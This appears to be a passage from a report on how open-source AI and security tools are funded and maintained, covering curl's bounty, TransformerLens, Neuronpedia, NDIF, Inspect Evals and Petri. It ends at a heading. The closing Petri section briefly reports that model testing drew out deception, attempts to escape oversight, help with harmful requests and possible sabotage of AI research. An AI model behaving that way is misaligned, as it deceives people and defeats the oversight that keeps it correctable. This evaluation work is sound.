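Changing the size of the bounty doesn't solve this. Suppose a careful researcher still needs $200 worth of time and has a 50 per cent chance of success, so a bounty has to exceed $400 to attract her. When everyone's costs were $200, any bounty between $400 and $20,000 would have attracted her and put off people with a 1 per cent chance. Once those people's costs fall to $2, only a bounty below $200 puts them off, and that is too small to attract her. If AI also cut her costs to $50, a bounty between $100 and $200 would work again, but the range is narrow and the project would have to guess it correctly.

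The same reasoning applies to feature bounties, where only the first acceptable pull request wins. Suppose all entrants for a $1,000 bounty have an equal chance of winning. If each entry costs $200 to produce, entering is worthwhile until there are five entrants, but if it costs $2, the limit rises to 500. Small bounties also start to attract strangers. A $30 bounty, typical of Bountysource, could never repay $200 worth of work, but a 7 per cent chance of winning it is enough to cover a cost of $2.

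There is much less published evidence on whether this has happened to feature bounties than there is for security reports. Stenberg wrote in January that other projects had complained about poor AI-written pull requests, but that curl had not yet had this problem. Automated tests may help by rejecting some bad code before a maintainer reads it, but they can't show whether the project wants the feature or whether anyone will be able to maintain it.

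### Deposits, reputation, invitations and paid review

A refundable deposit, which the sender loses if the report is rejected, can make bad submissions unprofitable. With the same invented figures, a $10 deposit turns an average profit of $8 on a report with a 1 per cent chance of acceptance into an average loss of $1.90. The careful researcher's average profit falls only from $300 to $295. A forfeited $50 deposit would also pay for the maintainer's hour.

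Stenberg rejected the idea of a deposit because handling payments from many countries, refunds and disputes would make more work for the project, and the charge would keep out some people with real findings. A project would also have to decide which reports should lose the deposit. About 43 per cent of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 described a real bug that was not a vulnerability, and keeping those deposits would penalise people for useful information.

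Judging submitters by their record of accepted work costs them nothing, but is easy to get around. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects their report as not applicable, but Stenberg found that this worried only experienced users, since a newcomer could open another account the next week. A project could instead accept submissions only from people who have already done good work for it. For feature bounties, this might exclude fairly few good fixes, because most of the winning fixes on Bountysource seem to have come from previous contributors. But newcomers would need some unpaid way to get a first contribution accepted.

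A stricter option is to accept reports only from invited people. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, and private schemes normally admit only people the company has chosen. Inspect Evals has also put limits on contributors. A project can also give the whole job to one specialist. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl as part of a collaboration with OpenAI and reported 22 issues, one of which the project had confirmed as a vulnerability by 12 June 2026, according to Stenberg's email of that date. The maintainers could deal with one skilled person, but somebody has to pay that person whether or not they find anything.

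Asking for proof is a less demanding option. Clubic reports that in March Google began to require either a demonstration that the flaw could be reproduced or a fix that the project had already merged. A demonstration makes a report quicker to check, but it is no longer good evidence of effort, because AI tools can produce one with what Stenberg calls "a prompt or two". Requiring a merged fix returns the work of checking to the maintainers.

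None of these measures pays the reviewers. In the invented example, a funder who paid for review would spend $6,000 on one accepted result, $5,000 of it for maintainers' time. That is expensive, but it would give the funder a good reason to keep bad submissions out, which it lacks when maintainers review them for free. Paying for review would work only if the maintainers had more hours to sell, and some of curl's maintainers have other jobs. Ellis and Bollampalli's *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, which used data from the Internet Bug Bounty, recommends paying for maintenance more broadly and adding a bounty last.

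### When AI also makes repairs cheaper

The tools that produce false reports can also find real faults and write the code to fix them. Before curl's bounty ended, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to an interview quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* notes that HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, has also warned against dismissing AI-generated reports outright.

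curl's experience with a scanning service from the AI company Anthropic gives some idea of how much work this saves. In November 2026 the service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, many with a suggested repair. The maintainers confirmed five of them and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 reports were about something real. Some of the suggested repairs were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting when Stenberg described the results, and most of the problems were ones that no user had ever run into. He was already wondering whether curl should stay in the scheme.

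Repairs that take little effort to write help a maintainer only if enough of them are fit to merge. Suppose a maintainer needs five hours to write a repair and one hour to review somebody else's. Reviewing submissions then saves time if more than one in five is fit to merge. Anthropic's reports might well have exceeded that rate, but if only 1 per cent of submissions were fit to merge, the maintainer would spend an average of 100 hours reviewing to save five hours of writing.

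A maintainer can also run the same tools and choose which faults to work on. If generating a repair costs $2, a $1,000 bounty mostly pays for something the project could get without a bounty. The money would be better spent on wages for the person who decides whether the repair is right.

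## TransformerLens and Neuronpedia: interpretability tools on short grants

Until early 2026, Bryce Meyer decided which fixes and additions went into TransformerLens. Grants paid for at least some of his time, and one covered only two months. Two other interpretability projects have been funded differently. Decode Research, which runs the website Neuronpedia, has drawn on several funders. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), at Northeastern University, has a four-year award from the US government.

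### Why each new model meant so much work

TransformerLens gives researchers one set of commands for reading and changing the activity of many language models. Developers arrange and name the parts of their models differently, so the library needs a way to find, say, the output of the third layer in each one. Before version 3.0, the library ran every model through its own code, so when a new family of models came out, someone had to rewrite that family's design inside the library and check that the copy behaved like the original.

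Larson (2026), the library's current maintainer, calls this "a beautiful design in theory" in *TransformerLens 3.0*, because a researcher could write an experiment once and run it on any supported model. In practice, each new model design took a lot of work to add, and any difference between the library's copy and the original could cause a bug. Support for new models fell behind the field, and requests piled up.

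Version 3.0 loads a model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and wraps it, unchanged, in a component called TransformerBridge. Each design has an adapter that identifies the model's parts, so the wrapper can attach the same reading and editing points to every design. Somebody still has to write the adapter, but it then works for every model with that design. Version 3.0 supported 48 designs and about 9,000 models at launch, while version 2.0 had launched with roughly two dozen model families.

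Adapters are also easier to check than most code. The library automatically compares the wrapped model's output with the original's, so a maintainer doesn't have to judge an adapter by reading it. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write the first draft of an adapter. This seems a good job for AI, since the draft can be tested against the original model.

But the release also created more maintenance work. TransformerLens will keep the old loading system throughout version 3, so its maintainers must maintain two systems. They also have to maintain the code that translates old names into new ones. Some options for spreading a large model over several processors were missing at launch, and Larson expected to spend the following month on bugs and pending pull requests.

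### Who paid for TransformerLens

The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to people working on AI safety, awarded Meyer $50,000 in August 2023, according to a payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. In early July, the fund had less than $1 million left, about a month's spending, according to *April 2023*, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). It had put on hold the weakest 40 per cent of the grants it otherwise wanted to make.

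The fund often set an individual's stipend at about 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry. One of its managers, Oliver Habryka, thought that self-employed people needed 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. An engineer who could earn $150,000 at a company would get a stipend of $105,000, which by Habryka's figures is worth the same as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500. She would be taking a pay cut of 42 to 50 per cent for a job that might end with the grant.

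In 2025 Meyer had a working prototype of TransformerBridge and asked for funding on Manifund. He requested $10,000 for two months of his own work (a rate of $60,000 a year) and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal was $30,000, which would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of the year.

One supporter wrote under the appeal that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Split across 500 repositories, $13,000 is $26 each, and some of these users could easily have paid the whole sum. Neel Nanda, who created the library and works at Google DeepMind, funded the two months instead.

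Meyer later reported that he had released a test version covering about 90 per cent of what people did with the old one. He also said that full-time development was funded until the end of the year, but did not name the funder. The table shows what is known about these payments and the period since.

| Date | Payer | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | Stipend for Meyer to build and improve interpretability tools |
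| 2025 | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | $13,000 requested | Two months' work on TransformerBridge by Meyer and Fabian |
| Later in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Full-time development until the end of the year |
| From February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Maintenance under Jonah Larson, who released version 3.0 on 17 April |

Jonah Larson took over as main maintainer in February 2026. He says that Meyer needed "to take a step back" but doesn't say why, so there is no good reason to blame the funding. It is also unclear who, if anyone, pays for Larson's time. He thanks many contributors in his announcement but doesn't mention a funder.

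The handover went fairly well because Larson had worked with Meyer in his previous job and already knew the code. He had followed the new version since the summer of 2025 and contributed to it since the autumn. Finding a replacement might have taken much longer for a library whose maintainer had no such former colleague. Funders could reduce that risk by paying a second person to learn the code, as Fabian's $3,000 did on a small scale.

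### How regranting works

Nanda was one of Manifund's regrantors, who each get a budget from donors and decide by themselves what to fund. According to Manifund, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and the programme has given $5.2 million since it began in 2023.

Manifund chooses the regrantors and sets their budgets, which started at $100,000 in 2025. Donors can leave those decisions to Manifund, add money to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate somebody new. Regrantors look for projects or pick from proposals on the website, and publish their reasons for each grant. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and within its rules before paying. It can veto any grant but says it will usually defer to the regrantor.

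Money can move quickly when there is no committee to convince. In 2023 Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation, and by 2025 it could get money into a bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days in the period that Bergal and colleagues cover.

Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5 per cent towards its own costs, which would have come to $100,000 if every donor had paid it on the $2 million. Ideally, each regrantor would spend at least five hours a month talking to recipients and writing up grants. For 13 people, that minimum adds up to 780 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. Regranting can take so little money and time because the regrantors learn most of what they need to know in their ordinary work. But this arrangement also means that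 nobody's main job is to notice when a maintainer is about to run out of money.

Since 2026, donors have also been able to make grants of their own choosing through Manifund. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that this helps people who keep their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account for future gifts. Otherwise, an independent maintainer would need to find a fiscal host before receiving money from such an account.

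### A regrantor who created the library

A funder who knew little about interpretability would have had trouble judging whether the old design was really a problem, whether wrapping the original models would solve it, and whether Meyer could do the work. Nanda, who had created the library and had suggested that Meyer apply, wrote under Meyer's appeal that he had often heard complaints about the old design.

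In the same comment, Nanda declared a conflict of interest. He had not been involved in TransformerLens for a while and would not benefit financially, but several of his projects would benefit from the new version. Declaring this lets others take it into account, but it doesn't make him neutral. The creator of a library is likely to think it worth improving, and may be slower to see that researchers would do better with a different one.

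Manifund allows regrantors to fund their own projects but examines those grants more closely. An older copy of the rules on Manifund also generally bars regrantors from paying their own salaries. Nanda's grant didn't closely resemble either case, and evidence besides his opinion supported it. Hundreds of repositories used the library, and Callum McDougall called it invaluable in creating ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers. The grant also led to the test version that Meyer had promised. It looks like a good decision, although a review by someone with no connection to the library would have made it safer.

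The larger risk is that several tools come to depend on the same person. Nanda also prompted at least two applications from Decode Research. If he had run out of money or become too busy, TransformerLens and Decode could both have lost a funder at the same time.

### Decode Research: several funders and a changing team

Decode Research maintains Neuronpedia and a library called SAELens. Both help researchers work with sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features have a meaning people can recognise, such as mentions of a particular city. Researchers can train and use these networks with SAELens, and anyone can look up features on the Neuronpedia website without running the model.

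Neuronpedia began as a game, and its first funding was a $2,500 grant from two Manifund regrantors in July 2023. At about the same time, Joseph Bloom received $25,000, which paid for six months of independent research and helped him release SAELens. Bloom and Neuronpedia later began working together. Neuronpedia's later funders, according to Manifund, were the Long-Term Future Fund, Superalignment Fast Grants, AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

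Manifund presents this story as one of its best results in an appeal for donations, so it is weak evidence of how a typical small grant turns out. It does show that $2,500 can keep a project going long enough to find out what its users want. A funder that only makes large grants would probably not have considered a grant that small.

Another grant paid for one large computing job. DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a big collection of sparse autoencoders, and Decode wanted to put their features on Neuronpedia. It planned to make 40 million dashboards, each a page about one feature, and to have an AI model write an explanation of what the feature responds to. It had already made about 20 per cent of the dashboards. In its Manifund proposal, Decode said it had agreed the sum in advance and would spend all of it on computing.

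This job could almost have been a bounty, because the result was easy to describe and count. It didn't cover staff time or the cost of keeping 40 million pages online. Nanda had suggested the application and expected to pay for at least part of the work. His employer, DeepMind, stood to benefit because Gemma Scope was its project. Austin Chen of Manifund supported the grant but found the public write-up "a bit sparse". Johnny Lin, Decode's engineer, apologised and added details, some of which he had held back in case DeepMind didn't want them published.

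Decode also lost Bloom, who now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, and Curt Tigges, the main team member with a research background. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, Nanda says he was sad about Tigges's decision to leave because the team needed a researcher alongside Lin. He asked David Chanin, whose research he admired, to apply for money to fill the gap, and funded the request in full. An ordinary grant committee probably wouldn't have known to ask Chanin to apply.

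Having several funders helps a project when one of them withdraws, but it doesn't stop staff from leaving. Bloom's move may well have been good for AI safety overall, since a government institute gained someone who knew the tools, but Decode had to replace his expertise.

Neuronpedia also raises money from the public through its donation page, *Decode*, which uses the nonprofit Ashgro as a fiscal host. Chanin is one of the listed donors. Paying an engineer would take many small gifts, so the donations are more likely to supplement Neuronpedia's budget than to cover it.

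Laboratories have also become important partners. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* records its first joint project with Anthropic in June 2025, then others with Anthropic, DeepMind and NDIF. It is unclear whether the companies pay for this work, but the partnerships give Neuronpedia new methods to offer its users, often soon after the research comes out. Neuronpedia made its code open source in March 2025 and released four terabytes of data, so other people could run a copy if Decode ever stopped.

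### NDIF and nnsight: public money for four years

Most universities don't have the computers to study the largest open models, which can have more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). NDIF hosts these models on shared machines, and researchers can experiment on them remotely using its open-source library, nnsight.

To repeat the Eiffel Tower experiment on one of these models, a researcher writes the code on her laptop, and NDIF runs it on its machines and sends back the result. She can also run the same code on a smaller model on her own computer. Many researchers can use the same copy of NDIF's model at once, so each needs only a small part of its time.

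The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for the project in May 2024. The computer scientist David Bau leads the project as principal investigator, according to Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028 and averages $2.25 million a year. Meyer and Fabian's $13,000 for two months is equivalent to $78,000 a year, about one twenty-ninth as much.

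The comparison overstates nnsight's funding, because the award also covers the shared computing service and a national training programme. The machines come from Delta, another NSF project at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF. NDIF is developing its training and user community with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

NSF committed even this money in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in a database of government awards, shows that NSF committed $1.61 million at the start and had raised this to $6.19 million by August 2025, only 69 per cent of the announced total. But with an end date four years away, a university can hire people for longer than a few months and promise other researchers a service.

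A lone maintainer would be very unlikely to get an award like this. NSF gave it to a university for a project that combined new software with computing and teaching. An application to spend four years fixing bugs in an existing library would be much weaker under NSF's criteria, which include intellectual merit and wider benefits. NDIF may face a similar difficulty in 2028, when it will have an established service to maintain and less new work to propose.

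### The cost of renewing

Two months was a sensible length for the TransformerBridge grant because Meyer had a prototype and a clear next step, and Nanda could see fairly soon whether the work was succeeding. If it had failed, Nanda would have lost at most $13,000.

Short grants work less well for upkeep because the maintainer has to keep applying. If each application takes three working days, applying for six two-month grants takes 18 days a year, compared with three for one annual grant. If she expects to wait 29 days for an answer, she also has to apply about halfway through each two-month grant, when she has little progress to report. Manifund's speed helps a lot, provided a regrantor is interested and still has money.

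Each renewal also adds a risk of losing funding. Suppose a maintainer has a 90 per cent chance of renewing each grant. On two-month grants, she needs five renewals to get through a year, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. On six-month grants, she needs only one renewal, so her chance is 90 per cent. A regrantor who likes the work may renew almost automatically, which would improve these odds but make the tool depend even more on that regrantor.

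Whole funds can depend on a few people in the same way. The Long-Term Future Fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing because its managers had decided to step back. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's head, Caleb Parikh, explains that they had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants he had been most excited about, including grants to individuals, had also taken too much time and created legal risks for the organisation that hosted the fund. He didn't want to pass the fund's name to a new team because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of the people who had run it.

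The closing fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team and about $1 million. It accepts applications from individuals at any time, and most of its grants should be below $150,000, so it could afford to pay a maintainer. However, it mainly wants early-stage projects, or new projects from existing organisations, and TransformerLens is well past the early stage. Its maintainers would probably have to ask for money to build something new and offer to spend whatever was left over on support, as Meyer did in 2025.

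## Inspect Evals: a government contract and gifts to fill the gap

Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for AI models, has had steadier income than TransformerLens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers use the collection, began paying for its upkeep under contract in January 2025. By that autumn, though, the contract didn't cover all the work the collection needed, and its maintainers asked donors on Manifund for $50,000 to cover three months.

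### A framework and a collection of tests

The collection runs on Inspect, AISI's evaluation harness, which JJ Allaire created and AISI released as open source in May 2024. According to AISI's online documentation, *Inspect*, a test has three parts. A dataset holds the questions, with correct answers or notes on how to mark them. A solver gets an answer from the model, either with a single request or by letting it work through many steps with tools. A scorer marks the answer, sometimes using another model. Inspect supplies common versions of all three parts, so an author often has to write only what is new about a test.

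More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because it had found "features which would take us months to build ourselves". Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, which now develops Inspect with AISI.

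Inspect Evals is a separate project with a different team. According to its *About the Register* page, it started in May 2024 as a handful of examples showing how to use Inspect. AISI presented it as a project of its own that November, in partnership with Arcadia Impact, in London, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own private versions of the same public tests, which wasted effort and meant that nobody else checked the code. Tests of AI agents had taken especially long to set up, but with the collection a researcher could run one with a single command.

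### What it takes to add a test

Most of the tests come from research papers, and somebody has to rewrite each one to run on Inspect. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), Abbas, Waggoner and Olive describe how they did this at Arcadia during the first eight months.

They first chose which tests to add, preferring those that other researchers cited, that were still difficult for the best models, and that covered subjects missing from the collection. A contributor in one of Arcadia's volunteer groups then wrote a plan for each test's scope, scoring and verification, and a project manager and another volunteer reviewed it before coding began.

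The contributor wrote the code, along with automated checks for any custom tools or scorers. A person then read the logs of a model's attempts, looking for loopholes and for broken tools that could make a capable model look incapable. The contributor also ran a leading model on the new version and compared its score with the published one. Any difference of more than 5 per cent had to be investigated. Such differences were fairly common, because papers often leave out exact settings, such as how much randomness the model used.

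Some differences would also have come from chance. Running a large test can be expensive, so contributors often used a random 10 to 20 per cent of the questions, or spent at most $100. Suppose they run 100 questions on a model that gets half of the full set right. Even if the new version is perfect, the model's score will differ from 50 per cent by more than five percentage points about a quarter of the time, and a contributor may then spend hours looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

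Models can also answer the same question differently each time, so the maintainers have to decide how many times to repeat it. Abbas and colleagues run 100 random questions ten times each and calculate two variances. The first, E[σᵢ²], measures how much a question's score varies between runs, averaged over the questions. The second, Var(x̄), measures how much the average scores vary between questions. They then choose a number of runs, K, large enough to make E[σᵢ²]/K much smaller than Var(x̄).

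If these variances are 0.09 and 0.16, one run of a 100-question test gives a score with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 5.0 percentage points. Five runs would reduce it to 4.2 points. Ten runs would cost twice as much as five but reduce it only to 4.1, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test.

When a test changes, someone has to repeat the manual checks, which Abbas and colleagues wanted to automate. Meanwhile, Arcadia was adding tests quickly by organising volunteers into five-week groups, each with five to ten engineers under one project manager. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, supported the coordination of these groups, while AISI funded development and maintenance. Open Philanthropy was therefore helping to add tests that AISI would have to pay to maintain. The collection grew from more than 70 tests in mid-2025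 to more than 90 in September 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026.

### The shortfall in autumn 2025

In its appeal on Manifund, Arcadia valued the work it had delivered under the AISI contracts at about £110,000, though it couldn't give an exact figure because the first contract also covered other work. It had also often paid contractors with its own money, for example to build a model for estimating costs.

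For September to November 2025, Arcadia expected £53,000 from AISI. It had asked for enough to increase its capacity from 1.5 full-time equivalents (FTE) to 3.0, but ended up with 1.2. It attributed this to limits on AISI's budget and a new rule that the contract price had to include value added tax (VAT) at 20 per cent.

If a customer pays £60,000 including VAT, the supplier keeps £50,000 and owes the other £10,000 in tax. With the same total budget, losing a sixth to tax would reduce 1.5 FTE to 1.25, which could explain most of the fall to 1.2. AISI is part of the UK government, which also collects the tax. The collection could therefore lose a quarter of a full-time job without the government as a whole saving anything on AISI's spending limit.

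Arcadia's main worry was slow responses, which users and contributors had complained about. It aimed to respond to new pull requests within three days, follow-ups within 24 hours and bug reports within three days. From past data, it estimated that meeting these targets more than 80 per cent of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineers' work, but it expected to have fewer than 45. Arcadia didn't say what period these hours covered, but it was probably a week, since 1.2 full-time jobs at 37.5 hours a week come to exactly 45 hours.

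The 68 hours did not include time for any growth in demand, improvements to existing tests, or urgent requests, which important users sometimes needed answered within about a day. Staff at AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had told Arcadia that they did not fully trust some of the tests and had to check them before use. Several organisations could therefore repeat the same checks, although Allaire had presented the collection as a way to avoid duplicated work.

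### Who paid the $50,000

The $50,000, worth about £37,000, would raise Arcadia's budget for the three months to £90,000 and pay for about three full-time-equivalent staff. Jay Bailey, the new technical lead, was due to start at 40 hours a week in mid-October, and the other four engineers worked part-time, between four and 30 hours a week each. Arcadia said that without the money it would have to cut either its engineers' hours, which would nearly stop reviews and repairs, or the managers who supervised the engineers and dealt with users.

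The budget figures aren't fully consistent. At £90,000 for 3.0 FTE, each FTE costs £30,000 for the three months, so £53,000 should have paid for nearly 1.8 FTE, not 1.2. Perhaps the lower figure counted only engineers, or Arcadia still had to take VAT out of the £53,000. A donor could reasonably have asked about the difference, since the answer affects how much extra work the gift would buy.

Manifund's regrantors, who decide individually how to spend donors' money, helped Arcadia reach its full target. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. It is unclear who gave the other $20,000.

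Hobbhahn wrote that the collection was valuable enough for a large funder to support it with "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars". Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over in the longer term. At £90,000 a quarter, the team would cost £360,000 a year, or about $490,000. The lower end of Hobbhahn's range might therefore not cover the staff Arcadia already wanted.

Hobbhahn was well placed to judge, but he also had an interest because his organisation builds its new tests on Inspect. Nanda said that evaluations were not his field and relied partly on the endorsements in the appeal. Arcadia printed every statement it received, and all five from people who used the tests in their work appear to be from AISI staff. Those five statements are good evidence that AISI's researchers found the collection useful, but AISI was already paying for it. A statement from a user outside AISI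 would have made a stronger case for donations.

### Anthony Duong's seven months

Hobbhahn also paid Anthony Duong to improve Inspect. Duong had previously worked on SAELens and Neuronpedia, two of the interpretability tools that regrantors had supported. He hoped for about $15,000 a month, roughly what he could earn in industry. Hobbhahn gave him $10,000 and, after the first month went well, another $10,000 to support him for one more month while he looked for longer-term funding.

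Duong had planned to work for two months but worked for seven, the last five without pay. The maintainers merged 56 of his pull requests: 28 in Inspect, 25 in Inspect Evals and three in related projects. His additions included support for Google's agents and a way to edit scores.

The two grants come to about $357 for each merged pull request. This sounds cheap, but it leaves out most of his time.

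| What is counted | Total | Per merged pull request |
|---|---|---|
| The two grants | $20,000 | $357 |
| Seven months at $10,000 a month | $70,000 | $1,250 |
| Seven months at $15,000 a month | $105,000 | $1,875 |

Even the highest figure excludes the cost of reviewing Duong's code. On Arcadia's budget of £30,000 per FTE for three months, an hour of staff time costs about £62. If reviewing a pull request took three hours, that would add about £185 ($250) to its cost. With Duong's time valued at $10,000 a month, each pull request would then have cost about $1,500, more than four times the $357.

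Counting pull requests also misses some of his work. He wrote documentation and examples, and investigated bugs he did not fix. Duong says Meridian Labs based its Inspect Harbor package on his code. Inspect Evals now directs users to that package for several well-known coding tests, so the code may have been one of his most useful contributions.

Duong's jobs were probably larger than those behind a typical $30 bounty on Bountysource, but the gap still suggests that such a bounty would buy little of a skilled engineer's time. His grants also let him choose the work as he went, and he could turn to open issues in Inspect Evals whenever he got stuck on Inspect. If each of the 56 changes had needed its own bounty, someone would have had to choose and price them all in advance.

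Duong asked for a third $10,000 to cover another month, but whether anyone paid it is unclear. Hobbhahn had called the first grant an "obviously good funding opportunity", and the results seem to support him, but Duong still didn't get stable pay. He worked for seven months on the two grants because he could afford to go unpaid for five of them, and funders can't plan on that.

### Keeping new tests outside the collection

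On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and apply to have it listed in a public register. In *About the Register*, the maintainers gave two reasons for the change.

One was conflicts between packages. A test should give the same result next year as it does today, so its author may want to require exact versions of all its packages. But if one test needs version 3 of a package and another needs version 4, users can't easily install both tests together. With the register, users install each test separately, so updating one cannot break another.

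The other reason was that users wanted reliable tests, but thoroughly checking every submission took too long and discouraged contributors. Inspect Evals now lists tests without putting them through its old quality process, and its maintainers plan to show users how well each test meets the project's standards. They compare this with Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, which also moved from one large collection to a list of packages stored elsewhere.

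Each entry in the register points to one exact version of a test's code. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, a program first checks that this version exists, that the repository is public and that the name isn't already in use. Claude then reads the code to check that the test can run and matches its description, and to look for anything dangerous, such as code that steals passwords. A maintainer can overrule Claude if it blocks a test by mistake. These checks take much less of the maintainers' time than a full review, but they can't confirm that the scores are right.

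The register saves money partly by leaving repairs to each test's author. Some authors will maintain their tests well, especially if they work for an organisation that uses them, but others will move on after finishing a paper. The frozen version will remain available, but it may contain errors that nobody corrects, or stop working when an outside service changes. Users would then be left with research code that has no maintainer, which is the problem Inspect Evals was meant to solve.

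After the May change, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still welcomed outsiders' bug fixes to existing tests and said to expect a review within a couple of days. By 25 September, though, the maintainers were accepting pull requests only from people they had approved beforehand, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that show it.

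The maintainers did not explain this rule. One possible reason is a flood of poor AI-written code, like the false reports that curl received, but there is no direct evidence of that here. The maintainers don't object to AI-written code as such, since the guide encourages contributors to use coding agents, provided that a person reviews and tests the result and writes their own replies to human reviewers. The maintainers also have instructions for agents to do routine upkeep, such as finding out why an automated test failed and proposing a fix.

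One sensible reason for the rule, though this is only a guess, is that reviewing a stranger's code could take the maintainers longer than making the fix themselves with an agent. In that case, a log that proves the fault may be more useful to them than the code.

An open bounty would now work badly for the existing tests, because only people with prior approval can submit fixes. A funder could still pay one of those people, or pay the maintainers directly. It is also harder for newcomers to start contributing than it was for Duong, because they can no longer pick an open issue and send in a fix.

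### Depending on one large customer

For most of its history, Inspect Evals has closely resembled the invented example of a tool that one institute values enough to fund while everyone else uses it for free. AISI has been a good customer. It paid for maintenance, which donors often avoid, and renewed its first contract. Its researchers use the tests, so they can tell whether the work is good and what to fix next. Six of them sent Arcadia detailed feedback in September 2025. Bailey had worked at AISI for 20 months before he became technical lead, so he knew what its researchers needed.

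But AISI's payments depended on its own budget, not on how much work the collection required. As users and contributors increased, the maintainers had more to review, but the growth didn't bring in more money as it would have with paying customers. For Arcadia, it mainly meant slower replies.

AISI's needs may change too. Michael Schmatz, who works there, praised the collection for making general tests easy to run, but wrote that running them was something his team "used to do" quite a bit. Other groups at AISI might still want the collection. If they stopped wanting it, researchers elsewhere could lose its maintainers because of a decision unrelated to their own needs.

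CAISI, METR and RAND all used Inspect Evals, so they had good reason to contribute, but Arcadia did not name any of them as a funder. CAISI based its version of the cybersecurity test Cybench on the one in the collection, and two of its staff sent Arcadia feedback.

If AISI had kept paying at its autumn rate, equivalent to £212,000 a year, it would have left £148,000 of the full team's £360,000 cost uncovered. CAISI, METR and RAND could have split that equally for about £49,000 each, well under half of what Arcadia's budget implies for one full-time person. Each might save that much in staff time if the tests became more reliable. But each could also expect AISI to keep paying, and CAISI, as a US government body, might have trouble justifying a payment to a British organisation for software it could already use for free.

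Hobbhahn's large funder would avoid this negotiation. But if it replaced AISI, the collection would still depend on one payer, which would probably use the tests less. It would be safer for a foundation to pay for general upkeep while AISI continued to buy the work it needed. Arcadia hoped to use the three months covered by the appeal to find a wider range of funders and partners.

It is unclear how far that search got. In a comment from around spring 2026, Jay, the project's head of technology, said AISI was still paying Arcadia to maintain the collection, with contractors working remotely. He added that a restructuring was under way and he didn't know how it would turn out. By September, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, had taken over as maintainer, and it was still the maintainer in November, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals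 0.30.0* (2026).

It is unclear who funds Generality Labs, how large its team is, and whether it has a current contract with AISI. The package still lists AISI as its author, but that does not show who pays for the work. Another institution deciding whether to rely on these tests would do well to ask, because a three-month contract gives it little time to arrange a replacement.

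## Petri, ROOST and EleutherAI's harness: tools held by nonprofits

Several nonprofits are responsible for shared testing tools. Generality Labs now maintains Inspect Evals, and Meridian Labs took over Petri from Anthropic in May 2026. ROOST started in 2025 with more than $27 million from technology companies and philanthropies, mostly for tools that deal with harmful content online. The research group EleutherAI has an older, well-known evaluation harness, but there is little sign of steady funding for it.

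### What Petri does

Petri uses AI models to test another model's behaviour. A researcher supplies a seed, a short description of a situation. One built-in seed tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. A model called the auditor turns the seed into a conversation. It plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, and can go back to an earlier point if an approach fails. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation, scores the tested model from 1 to 10 on up to 38 kinds of behaviour, and cites the messages behind each score.

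Anthropic released Petri, which came out of the Anthropic Fellows programme, in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri* reports a trial of 14 leading models with 111 seeds, which drew out deception, attempts to escape oversight and help with harmful requests. The tool now has more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Testing one model on every seed would take about 5,100 turns if each conversation ran to the default limit of 30. A full run typically takes a few hours, and the user pays for all three models.

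Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

### Why Anthropic gave it away

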